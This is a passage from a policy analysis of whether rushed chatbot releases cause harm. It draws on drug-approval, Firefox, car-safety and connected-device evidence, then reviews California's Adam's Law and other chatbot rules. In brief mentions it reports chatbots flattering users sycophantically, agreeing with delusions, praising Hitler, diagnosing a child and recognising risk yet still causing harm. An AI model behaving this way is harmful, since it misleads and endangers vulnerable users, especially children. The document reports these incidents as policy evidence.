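Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. The evidence is stronger for the EU than for the United States, where the estimate is statistically significant only at a loose threshold once the researchers compare drugs for the same disease approved in the same year.

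The researchers checked two other explanations. December's drugs were no more novel than others, so regulators did not seem to be leaving their hardest cases until then. Nor did companies seem to be timing risky applications to fall due in the year-end rush, because drugs that should have been due in December, judging by their application dates, were no more dangerous. Problems were also worse in years with a bigger rush. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, each December drug in the United States had about 10% more reported adverse effects.

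Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. For the lower figure, they start with 77 December approvals a year in the United States and EU and about 1,200 adverse reports for a typical drug. A 20% increase in reports gives 77 × 1,200 × 0.2, or about 18,500 extra reports. In the United States, 7.6% of reports involve a death, and applying that rate gives about 1,400 deaths. The estimate is rough, since a report shows only that someone suspected the drug, and the calculation treats the whole increase as the result of haste. Cohen and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the rush does more harm than good. If regulators are normally too cautious, a hasty approval may help more patients than it hurts.

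They propose that a regulator either limit each month's approvals to twice the average of the previous 11 months, or hold drugs approved in the rush for a second look in early January. The second idea would suit chatbots well. A company that had to launch on a particular day could repeat its main safety tests a few weeks later, when staff had time to investigate odd results, and correct the product if necessary.

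### How far the drug evidence applies to chatbots

A drug reaches the FDA after human trials that typically last five to ten years, and the FDA doesn't profit from selling it, so a deadline rushes only the final check by an outside reviewer. A chatbot company runs most of its own tests and decides for itself whether the results are good enough, so haste could affect the testing as well as the decision. In this respect, the drug studies may understate the danger of rushing a chatbot release.

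They probably overstate it in another respect, because OpenAI replaced its sycophantic update within days, while a drug label can stay wrong for years. But in the study by Downing and colleagues, the typical gap between approval and the first safety event was 4.2 years, slightly longer than ChatGPT had existed by December 2026. If harms from chatbots are as slow to appear, being able to fix chatbots quickly won't help much.

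No one could yet repeat these studies with chatbots. Researchers can count drug withdrawals and warnings because one agency issues them, and they can count adverse effects because doctors, patients and manufacturers report them to a central database. Even then, widely used drugs get more reports than rarely used ones. With chatbots, researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a serious failure. They could then compare versions released within days of a rival's launch with versions released at quieter times. But the drug studies needed hundreds of approvals to detect an effect, far more than the number of major chatbot releases so far.

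The studies suggest that if a law required official approval before each chatbot release and set a deadline for that approval, the agency might rush too.

### Firefox moves to six-week releases

Mozilla used to release a major version of its Firefox web browser about once a year. In 2011 it switched to one every six weeks, partly because Google's Chrome browser was updating faster and taking Firefox's users. Mozilla argued that small, frequent releases also improve quality.

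In *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues tested this by comparing versions from the year before the switch with versions from the year after. The team and much of the code stayed the same, so this comparison is cleaner than one between two companies. The researchers extended the work in *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (2015).

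| Measure | Change after the switch |
|---|---|
| Bugs reported per day after release | No significant difference |
| Crashes per day | No significant difference |
| Typical running time before a crash | Fell from 660 seconds to 360 |
| Typical time to fix a bug | Fell from 16 days to 6 |
| Share of bugs fixed during testing | Fell |

Faster releases did not produce the large increase in bugs that critics expected. But the comparison covers only a few major versions and includes only bugs linked to crashes, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

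The results for crash timing and repairs are hard to interpret. After the switch to faster releases, Firefox crashes happened sooner after the user opened the browser. But one of the two Mozilla engineers who answered the researchers' questions said that several other big projects had started at about the same time, including one to reduce memory use. Bugs were also fixed more quickly, but this may partly be because developers fixed a smaller share of them and left harder ones for later versions. An earlier comparison by Baysal and colleagues, however, found that Firefox, then still on slow releases, fixed bugs faster than Chrome did, although the difference could have been due to chance.

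Later research adds some drawbacks, including delays in getting finished fixes to users. *The Impact of Rapid Release Cycles on the Integration Delay of Fixed Issues* (2017) notes that 98% of completed fixes and features missed at least one release under Firefox's rapid release cycle. In *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle*, da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) concluded that rapid releases "may not be a silver bullet" for getting fixes to users. They found that issues fixed during the current cycle had priority under the six-week schedule, while the backlog had priority under the slower one.

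Testing also changed. In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues analysed 312,502 runs of Firefox's mostly manual tests and found that testing under rapid releases was narrower but examined the riskiest features more deeply. That is a sensible use of limited time if the testers know where the risks are. OpenAI misjudged where they were in April 2025, when its launch tests included none for sycophancy.

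### Frequent releases with long testing

Mozilla released a new version of Firefox every six weeks, but tested each one for 18 weeks first, in a staged rollout with three six-week stages. The first stage had about 100,000 users, the second a million and the third 10 million. Mozilla could keep to the six-week schedule because it had several versions in progress at once.

The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. Suppose a company releases a version every 11 weeks, OpenAI's recent average, and the law lengthens testing from one week to four. Each version comes out three weeks later than it otherwise would, but the interval between versions can stay at 11 weeks, so the delay doesn't accumulate. To keep that pace, the company would need enough testers and computing power to test one version while training the next. If its rivals didn't have to follow the rule, it would still be three weeks behind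 them with each release. Because longer testing doesn't have to mean fewer releases, someone who favours frequent updates could reasonably support it.

Mozilla also had a faster route for urgent repairs, which could skip some of the stages. In *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?*, Castelluccio, An and Khomh (2017) warn that patches rushed through this way can break something else. Urgent chatbot fixes carry the same risk if they skip the full testing window.

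The Firefox example can't show how well a company would notice harm. When the browser crashes, it automatically sends Mozilla a report. A chatbot that encourages a delusion keeps running normally, so it triggers no such report. Repairing a fault within six days depends on someone recognising it on the first day. A browser bug is also often confined to one piece of code, but retraining a chatbot to correct one behaviour can change its responses in unrelated conversations. A quick chatbot repair therefore needs wider retesting than a quick browser repair.

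### Safety standards for cars

The largest estimate of what a legal minimum can achieve comes from cars. Standards set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, according to the agency's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, which takes the figure from a technical report by Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024). The trade magazine Collision Repair reports that the standards also prevented 49 million nonfatal injuries. It says NHTSA puts the benefits to society at $17.3 trillion and the costs at roughly $1 trillion.

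NHTSA wrote the rules it is now evaluating, so it has an interest in a high estimate of lives saved, but its basic method is sound. Since 1975, it has evaluated safety technologies by analysing real crashes of vehicles that had them. It can then estimate how many more people would have died without each technology.

It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the law. An earlier NHTSA study, reported by the magazine Safety+Health, found that vehicle safety technologies had saved more than 600,000 lives since 1960. That total includes 115 people saved by lap belts in 1960 itself, eight years before the first federal standard. Some carmakers were clearly fitting safety equipment without a federal requirement, and would probably have fitted more over time. If they would have provided 30% of the benefit anyway (an invented figure), the rules would still be an enormous success, with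 credit for about 600,000 of the 860,000 lives saved.

A standard may also need support from other policies. By 2012, vehicle safety technologies were saving 27,621 lives a year, partly because 86% of people wore their seat belts. Seat belts only work when people wear them, and a chatbot's teen settings likewise don't protect a teenager who signs up as an adult.

Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, and don't wait for NHTSA to approve each model. This avoids the queue that makes drug regulators rush, but it also lets a company sell an unsafe product until someone catches it. For chatbots, which change every few weeks, self-certification with spot checks seems more practical than approval in advance, provided the penalties for a false certificate are high.

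The number of lives saved by car standards makes the case for minimum safety standards for chatbots look stronger than it is. Police and hospitals record road deaths, engineers understand what a seat belt does in a collision, and a car keeps much the same brakes and belts for years after it leaves the factory. Chatbot harm is harder to trace to a cause, and the version involved may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates. Car standards show that a minimum can save many lives when regulators know which protections work, but regulators are still learning which ones work for chatbots.

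### Whether people respond by taking more risks

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the early car standards had saved no lives overall. He reasoned that drivers weigh the benefits of fast or careless driving against the danger, so they speed more if seat belts make crashes less deadly. Crashes would then become more frequent, and pedestrians, whom seat belts don't protect, would be worse off.

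The number of vehicle occupants killed equals the number of crashes multiplied by the average deaths per crash. Suppose a standard cuts deaths per crash by 20%. If drivers don't change their behaviour, total deaths also fall by 20%. If crashes rise by 10%, deaths still fall by 12%, because 0.8 × 1.1 is 0.88. Crashes would have to rise by 25% to cancel the benefit.

Peltzman concluded that drivers had completely cancelled the standards' benefit. He used data from before the standards to predict what the death rate would have been without them, and found that the actual rate was no lower. His result depends on that prediction being accurate. If he left out something that was making roads more dangerous in those years, his prediction would have been too low, and he would have missed a real benefit.

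Later tests mostly contradict the claim of a full offset. Crandall and Graham (1984) found some offsetting behaviour, but far too little to cancel the gains from the equipment. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) used differences in when American states introduced seat-belt laws to estimate the effect of belts. They found that belts saved lives, though fewer than NHTSA had claimed, and no significant evidence that people who wore them drove more carelessly. These findings suggest that safety standards can achieve something, but Peltzman's argument is still a good reason to measure results on the road instead of assuming that a device will work as well as it does in a laboratory.

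Chatbot users could respond to a standard in a similar way. A parent who sees that a chatbot meets an official minimum might stop checking on a child's conversations, and an adult might trust its medical advice more. If the standard halved the rate of dangerous replies but people had twice as many sensitive conversations, the number of dangerous replies would stay the same. Whether people would change their behaviour that much is unknown, but researchers could find out by recording how they use a chatbot before and after it gains an official label. It would help if the label listed the dangers the test covered instead of simply calling the product safe.

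### Security minimums for connected devices

The United Kingdom's rules for internet-connected products are a closer match to chatbots, because they regulate software that companies can update after sale. Under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, makers of products such as smart televisions, doorbells and baby monitors have had to meet three requirements since 29 April 2024:

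- They may not ship devices with a shared or easily guessed default password.
- They must tell the public how to report a security flaw.
- They must state the minimum period for which the product will receive security updates.

The government introduced a voluntary code of practice in 2018 and turned these parts of it into law after too few manufacturers followed it. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

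The password rule is a design standard. The other two require companies to publish information, and the law doesn't say how long the update period must be. A manufacturer could comply by promising only a few months of updates, although shoppers could see the promise and choose another product. An inspector can check compliance with all three rules by opening a box or visiting a website. The rules are also cheap to follow, even for a small company, so they avoid most of the fixed-cost problem in the economic models of minimum quality.

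Chatbot regulators could copy the second and third almost word for word, requiring every company to provide a way of reporting dangerous conversations and to say how long it will keep fixing safety faults in each model. The third would be especially useful to businesses that build chatbots on another company's model, because they may keep using an old version long after its developer has moved on to a new one.

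The password rule is harder to copy for chatbots. Security experts had known for years that attackers take over devices by trying default passwords, so the government could ban a specific fault. A few chatbot faults are nearly as clear, such as romantic role-play with an account that the company knows belongs to a child. But sycophancy has no single feature that an inspector can check for, as they can with a default password.

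Evidence of compliance would also not be enough to show that the rules made people safer. Even if every doorbell on sale had its own password, attackers might have moved on to other weaknesses. To measure the effect on safety, researchers would need to compare how often attackers broke into similar devices sold before and after April 2024. Old devices would complicate the comparison, since people may keep a television for a decade and the rules apply only to new sales. A chatbot rule would be easier to evaluate in this respect, because a company can switch all the users of its own app to a compliant version on the same day.

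## Laws and published standards that set a minimum

California now requires much more of chatbot companies than the United Kingdom requires of the makers of connected devices. Its Senate Bill 1119 (SB 1119), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, requires companies to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. The bill is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Legislators and campaigners elsewhere have chosen other kinds of minimum standard, most of which would not delay a release.

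### California's first chatbot law

Adam's Law builds on SB 243, which has applied since January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes customer service bots, video game characters that talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants.

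SB 243 bars a company from offering such a chatbot unless the company has a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The procedure must include referring users to crisis services, and the company must publish the details. It must also tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. For users the company knew were minors, the original law also required a break reminder every three hours and some limits on sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

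None of this requires a company to test a model before release, so a company could replace the model behind its chatbot every week and still comply with the same written procedure.

From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users were in danger, that the company had become better at noticing, or that its filter was reacting to harmless remarks. It also won't show what else the chatbot said, which matters because in the Singapore-led test, Grok usually recognised the risk and still did harm.

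### Who Adam's Law covers

The new law uses the same definition of a companion chatbot. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) point out that a product can meet that definition without being designed for companionship, so some general-purpose chatbots probably will.

The duties fall on the "operator", whoever makes the chatbot available to people in California, so the law applies to the product rather than the underlying model. A small company that builds a companion app on another company's model is responsible for the app, even though it can't retrain the model.

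Most of the duties apply only to operators that let children use their chatbots. An operator that bars children must still check ages and publish a general description of how it does so. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because it doesn't allow users under 18. That slightly overstates the exemption, because adults-only services must also check ages.

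An operator that doesn't check ages must treat every user as a child. Adults would then face a two-hour daily limit, so few companies are likely to choose this. Apps will mostly rely on the user's device to check age. Under another California law, phones and computers will record the user's age at set-up and send each app the user's age range (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult).

Websites often won't receive that signal. Eichen and Leong expect the standard for these sites to come from rules that California's attorney general proposed in May 2026. The proposal accepts government identity documents, age estimates from face scans, and cryptographic methods that reveal only a user's age group. It does not accept a user's own statement of their age. A child who borrows a parent's phone would still be identified as an adult.

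### The duty before release

From 1 July 2027, an operator that allows children to use its chatbots must complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified one. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lists four kinds of harm to consider: physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination.

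The operator must summarise the results of any tests for each harm and describe its methods, including the public benchmarks it consulted and any experts who helped it develop new tests. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must justify running no other tests. It must then take and document measures that reasonably reduce the risks it found. The operator must complete all of these steps before the chatbot goes live.

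This is a process standard, and its only requirement about results is that the measures be reasonable. It sets no pass mark or minimum testing time, and no official has to approve the release. The operator doesn't have to publish the assessment or routinely send it to the state. If a company ran SAFE-Teen, failed 40% of the criteria, added a better system prompt and documented it all, it might well comply, provided a court thought the new prompt was a reasonable response.

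The duty could still have made a difference in April 2025, when OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy. A company in that position would have to write down which tests it had run for psychological harm to children, which would make an obvious gap harder to overlook.

California nearly adopted a much stricter law in 2025. AB 1064 would have banned companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviours, such as encouraging self-harm. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for legislators, Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared it could unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether. His concern was reasonable, since even the best chatbots in the comparative tests sometimes failed, and a company could hardly claim that such failures were unforeseeable.

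### What counts as a substantial modification

The law defines a substantial modification as a new version, new release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". It doesn't define "materially", so the operator has to make the first judgement about whether an update qualifies.

A new model such as GPT-6.2 would clearly be a material change in performance, unlike a new colour for the send button. Most of the failures described earlier involved changes that fall between these two. OpenAI considered its sycophantic GPT-4o update too subtle to announce actively, although it changed how the chatbot treated people within days. With hindsight the update was a material change, but a company applying the law honestly on the day of release might have decided it wasn't.

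Small changes can also add up, as they did in that update. If a company released one small change a month for three months, it might judge none of them material and never assess the combination. The text doesn't specify which earlier version to compare an update with. Comparing each update with the last fully assessed version would close this gap, and a regulator or court could reasonably read the law that way.

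Changes to a system prompt should count as a release if they affect behaviour enough, because the definition covers the chatbot and not just the model. The change that made Grok praise Hitler would have counted if it had been intentional. But xAI said it was accidental, and a company can't assess a release it doesn't know it is making.

The law has no exception for urgent repairs, so a safety fix meant to change performance materially would need an assessment first. OpenAI's October 2025 update, which helped GPT-5 Instant recognise distress, was plainly such a fix. Since the law sets no minimum length for the assessment, a company could probably meet the duty with a quick, focused check. However, a careless company could also do only a quick check on an entirely new model.

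### A company that updates every month

Suppose a company updates its chatbot monthly and each assessment, including any fixes, takes three weeks. If three updates a year are material, the company needs three assessments. If all 12 are, it needs 12, or 36 weeks of assessment work a year.

Assessment delays each version by three weeks, but the company can still release monthly by overlapping work on successive versions, as Mozilla did with Firefox. If an assessment took six weeks, the company would sometimes have two under way at once and would need more staff. It can reduce its costs by reusing tests, and one assessment may cover several similar chatbots.

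An operator that releases 12 updates a year will also be tempted to classify borderline updates as immaterial. If an assessment costs $50,000 (an invented figure), classifying nine of the 12 as immaterial saves $450,000 a year, which might matter to a small company but would hardly matter to a large one. The law doesn't require operators to record why they classified an update as immaterial, though such a requirement would have discouraged this with little extra work.

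### Audits

Existing chatbots need an outside audit by 1 January 2029 and then every two years. After its first audit, a chatbot also needs a new one before any substantial modification that the company's own assessment shows will increase the risk to children.

That last rule could delay a release much longer than the assessment does. If an audit took two months, a company with monthly updates would usually do better to remove the risky change than to wait, which is a good result if the company does remove the risk. But the company writes the assessment that triggers the audit, so it also has a reason to conclude that the risk hasn't increased.

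The auditor checks whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them, and reviews how the operator tested its safeguards. The law doesn't require the auditor to run test conversations. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report for cause, while the public sees only a high-level summary. The audit text has two slightly different versions with the same timetable, and which one applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 2027.

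Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits, though not from risk assessments. This partly addresses the objection that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. It probably also exempts the makers of most specialised companion apps, which did worst in the Singapore-led test, from audits. Character.AI has announced a ban on users under 18, so most of the law may not apply to it anyway if its age checks work.

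| Date | What begins in California |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | SB 243's crisis procedures and notices |
| January 2027 | Age checks under Adam's Law |
| July 2027 | Risk assessments, protective defaults, limits on advertising, and SB 243's annual reports |
| January 2028 | A public complaints system run by the attorney general |
| January 2029 | First independent audits |
| January 2032 | Audits for operators with revenue under $500 million |

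### Protections after release

A child's account must start with push notifications and memory of past conversations switched off. The default limits are one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. However, 16- and 17-year-olds can have memory on by default if the company has effective controls to stop it from weakening other safeguards. These are design standards, so most are easy to check.

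The operator must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest, attempting to diagnose a condition, discouraging breaks, and flattering a child out of proportion to the context. Because the duty is to take reasonable measures, a single bad answer is not automatically a violation. If a chatbot told a child that they probably had a disorder, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in SAFE-Teen, a court would ask what the operator had done to prevent such answers.

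If a child appears to be in imminent danger of suicide, the operator must either alert a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents, but the final text generally lets them choose either option. However, they must notify a parent, where practicable, once they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. They must also keep the relevant records for at least three years.

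California's law doesn't require companies to report individual incidents to the state or to recall a faulty chatbot. In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states asked AI companies for recall procedures and a public commitment to publish safety test results before each rollout. Both measures would address the pace of releases more directly than anything in the final law.

### Penalties

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If a company negligently skipped an assessment and a court decided that all of its 200,000 young Californian users were affected, the maximum would be $1 billion. For an app with 2,000 such users, it would be $10 million, which might be more than the company is worth. A court could set a much lower figure, and it is unclear which children it would count as affected by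 a skipped assessment.

Families can also sue, but only over the crisis procedures, defaults, notices and behaviour rules, and only if the child suffered actual harm. They can't sue under this law over a skipped risk assessment or audit. Only public prosecutors can therefore enforce the duties most relevant to rushed releases, and they will rarely know that an assessment is missing unless an employee tells them or they demand documents after something has gone wrong.

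### Liability without a testing duty

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would leave testing to the companies and make them pay for injuries. Their central duty would be to ensure that using a chatbot "does not cause injury to a user" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). A provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care. The bill covers users of any age and nearly every kind of chatbot, including those for customer service and office work. A committee approved it by five votes to one, with one abstention, in October 2026, and it was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-November.

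The bill follows a model that EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay wrote for state legislatures. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) classifies chatbots as products and bars companies from using conversations to target advertising. Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026) sets a liability rule and adds design duties for features likely to cause minors serious harm, such as compulsive use or emotional dependence.

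Strict liability can't delay a release directly. A company in New Jersey could launch a new, untested AI model every day if it was willing to pay for any harm that resulted. As in Shavell's model, its decision to test would depend on how many injured users sue and whether it has the money to pay them.

Industry groups reject the idea that a chatbot is a product. The trade association NetChoice argues in *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois HB5044, the Chatbot Liability Act* (2026) that existing fraud and negligence laws already deal with bad actors without punishing responsible developers. Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026) records that the bill, which has nearly the same wording as New Jersey's, went back to the Rules Committee in March. Courts may settle the question before legislators do. In a Florida case over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, a judge let a product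 liability claim against Character.AI go ahead, but the parties then settled, so the case produced no final ruling.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses a duty of care, which resembles ordinary negligence law. This is easier on careful companies than strict liability, but they can't know in advance what a court will consider reasonable. California considered a similar duty in one version of SB 1119, which required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of harm to a minor, according to CalMatters' successive summaries of the bill (2026). Legislators removed that duty before the final vote. It could have covered dangers that the law's list of 14 behaviours leaves out.

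### Rules in Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025, including those that exploit a person's age in ways likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Since August 2026, companies have also had to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Developers of the most powerful models must test them for large-scale risks and report serious incidents. These duties can delay a release, but they mainly address dangers such as cyberattacks rather than harm to individual users, such as a lonely teenager using a companion app.

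The EU is also extending strict liability to software. For products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, a victim will still have to prove that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. Compensation can cover medically recognised psychological harm. New Jersey's duty is potentially stricter because it depends on whether the chatbot caused an injury.

England's Department for Education has published product safety standards for generative AI in schools. They include filtering harmful content and testing new versions before release, and a 2026 revision added standards on emotional dependence and manipulation. They influence suppliers mainly because schools can refuse to buy products that don't meet them. Suppliers therefore have a reason to hold back untested updates from schools, but could still release them to everyone else.

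British legislators called for product-style testing of chatbots in November 2026, but their call has no legal force yet. If a government required an independent test before a chatbot could be sold, that would slow releases more than any of the other proposals here. It would also create an official queue of the kind that drug regulators have tended to rush through.

| Law or proposal | Type of standard | Could it delay a release? |
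|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Process, with some design rules | Only if the company has no crisis procedure |
| California's SB 1119 | Process and design | Yes, until the company finishes its assessment and, in some cases, an audit |
| New Jersey's A5607 and the People-First bill | Strict liability; Fairplay's version adds design duties | Not directly |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Duty of care | Not directly, unless reasonable care requires more testing |
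| England's standards for schools | Process and design | For sales to schools |
| EU AI Act | Bans, notices, and testing of the most powerful models | Yes, mainly for large-scale risks |
| British legislators' call | Product-style testing | Not yet; possibly if it becomes law |

None of these sets a required score on a named test.

### Conflicting state rules

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, has objected that such laws create a patchwork of rules across states, that age verification causes problems of its own, and that the harms are too vaguely defined. Other critics share all three objections.

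New Jersey's bill would generally bar companies from keeping chat logs for more than two years, while California requires them to keep some records of children at risk for at least three. A company could obey both by treating users in each state differently, but it would need two systems and would have to know where each user lives. Such differences will multiply because so many states now regulate chatbots.

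Legislators have removed some overlap between laws after hearing about it. The trade association TechNet complained that SB 1119 duplicated the minor-specific notices in SB 243, and the final version of SB 1119 deleted the older notices. Eichen and Leong expect that largely the same methods of estimating age will satisfy both California and Colorado. Companies may also follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, as the consultant Ross Barnes predicted to Newsweek. That would create a single national standard without Congress, but the strictest legislature would be deciding for the whole country.

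A federal law could override the state rules, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and his accompanying plan for federal legislation would leave state child-safety protections in place.

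Congress had not acted by the end of August 2026, when OpenAI endorsed California's bill "in the absence of federal action". The White House accord that followed is voluntary, so it doesn't override any laws. In early October, WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) described a "growing tension at the heart of U.S. AI governance". Adam's Law provides that it doesn't require anyone to violate federal law. A weak federal standard that blocked stricter state standards would be worse for users than the patchwork of state laws, while a federal minimum that states could exceed would leave some differences between states.

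### Age checks and vague harms

Age checks reduce adults' privacy somewhat in order to give children more protection. The device signal is fairly unintrusive, since it reveals only an age group. Face scans and identity documents are more intrusive, and people may hesitate to identify themselves to a chatbot before discussing depression or debt. Age checks can also restrict adults by mistake. If a website had a million adult users and its age estimates misclassified 3% of them as minors, 30,000 adults would get a two-hour limit until they proved their age.

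Without age checks, teenagers can easily sign up as adults. The alternative to checking ages is to give every user the same protections, which makes sense for crisis referrals but much less sense for time limits or restrictions on romantic fiction.

The law may also encourage companies to exclude minors, because a company that does so avoids the assessments, defaults and audits. Some teenagers would then lose a fairly safe chatbot and turn to a worse one, perhaps a model they can download. The companies' published age policies after July 2027 will show whether they are excluding minors.

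A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child" was nearly impossible to interpret because children differ so much in development and resilience. Courts have long applied similar phrases to adults, and the law could hardly list every way to hurt a child. But the objection has some force, because clinicians in SAFE-Teen agreed only moderately about which replies were failures. A company that consulted good experts could still guess wrong.

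Legislators revised the ban on sycophancy in response to one complaint. The July draft banned "excessively sycophantic" responses and defined sycophancy partly by whether its main purpose or effect was to increase engagement, which would be hard for an outsider to prove. The final law bans excessive praise or flattery out of proportion to the context. This is easier to judge from a transcript, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that calmly agrees with a delusion.

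### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and companies may argue that a chatbot's answers are protected. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought they mostly aren't, because a chatbot has no rights of its own and its developers don't choose each sentence. The committee's analysis relies partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested in a 2024 Supreme Court case that protection may weaken as technology makes a system's output depend less directly on a person's choices. The judge in the Setzer case also rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence at an early stage.

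This reasoning doesn't settle the matter, because developers deliberately shape a chatbot's answers through post-training and system prompts, so some answers may express the company's views. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh and his co-authors expect it to be hard to decide how much human involvement is enough. Users, including teenagers who want to ask about sex or drugs, also have their own rights to receive information.

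The list of forbidden behaviours in Adam's Law is more open to legal challenge than the time limits and crisis procedures, which regulate how a product works. A court reviewing the list would have to look at what the chatbot said, although much of the list covers things that an adult could get into legal trouble for saying to a child. The law also expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

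The risk assessment may be vulnerable in court too. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California rule that required online services to write reports on whether their designs could expose children to harmful content, because the rule probably compelled companies to express opinions. The chatbot assessment differs in important ways, since it concerns the output of the company's own product and the company doesn't routinely submit it to the state. If a court still found the two rules too similar, California would lose the part of the law that comes closest to slowing a hasty release.

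### Why OpenAI backed Adam's Law

OpenAI's support was a reversal. Forlini reports that in 2025 the company favoured a national approach and sympathised with the proposed moratorium on state laws. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*, OpenAI's lobbyists had also opposed an earlier bill co-sponsored by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. In January 2026 the two organisations merged their rival ballot proposals on chatbots and children into one, which Common Sense Media (2026) called the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the country. Other child-safety groups objected to a company helping to write its own rules, and the partners dropped the proposal. Much of its framework then reappeared in SB 1119.

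OpenAI (2026) gave safety reasons in a letter to Newsom on 28 August, praising the bill's risk assessments, independent audits and crisis support, and saying protections for teenagers should apply automatically. The company's record gives these reasons some credibility. It had already introduced parental controls, age prediction and rules against romantic role-play with minors. It also supported mandatory audits that industry groups were opposing, and a default time limit that could reduce teenagers' use of ChatGPT.

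Supporting the bill also had commercial advantages for OpenAI. The company had launched ChatGPT for Teens ten days before the letter, so it had already paid for some of what the law would require from its competitors. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), the company's head of global policy stressed that AI "is not social media" and welcomed the bill's treatment of ChatGPT's memory feature. OpenAI had good reason to want AI treated separately from social media, because on the day Newsom signed Adam's Law, he also signed a bill that forces social media companies to either drop "addictive" features for users under 16 or exclude those users.

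The bill also became easier for companies to accept between the July committee hearing and the final vote, with one important exception.

| Subject | July 2026 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Audits | Every year | Usually every two years, with smaller operators exempt until 2032 |
| Full audit report | Always goes to the attorney general | Goes to the attorney general on request, for cause |
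| Child at serious risk | Alert a linked parent within 12 hours | In an imminent suicide risk, alert a parent or connect the child to a crisis line |
| Memory | Off, with data deleted within 48 hours, unless a parent agrees | Off, with an exception for ages 16 and 17 |
| Families' lawsuits | Could include punitive damages | Actual damages, legal costs and court orders |

The exception is the risk assessment. Under the July draft, a company that updates monthly could have done one assessment a year, leaving most of its updates unexamined. The final version ties assessments to releases, so companies that update often must do more of them. OpenAI still supported it.

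It is unclear how much OpenAI influenced the other changes. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reports that Altman tried to reach the governor in the last week of August and that an amendment that Friday narrowed families' right to sue. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part in the negotiations, and an OpenAI spokesperson described them as "equally involved". McQue's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026) reports that companies have sought exemptions in other states too.

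OpenAI's positions suggest that it will accept rules it can plan for, including some that cost it money, but wants to limit damages it can't predict. It didn't join the trade associations in opposing audits, so money probably wasn't its only motive. Safety may not have been its only motive either, since it didn't push for audits of small companion apps before 2032 or for the duty to avoid unreasonable risk. Its position on liability is more revealing. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reports that it backed a bill elsewhere that would limit what developers owe after a disaster.

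## Surveys on safety rules and slower releases

Most people in the United States and Britain tell pollsters they would accept slower AI development in return for safety rules. Polls with many wordings find this, so a legislature that passes a law like California's is probably not acting against public opinion. But most of the questions are about AI in general rather than chatbots, and pollsters rarely ask whether people would give up anything of their own.

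### Choosing between safety and speed

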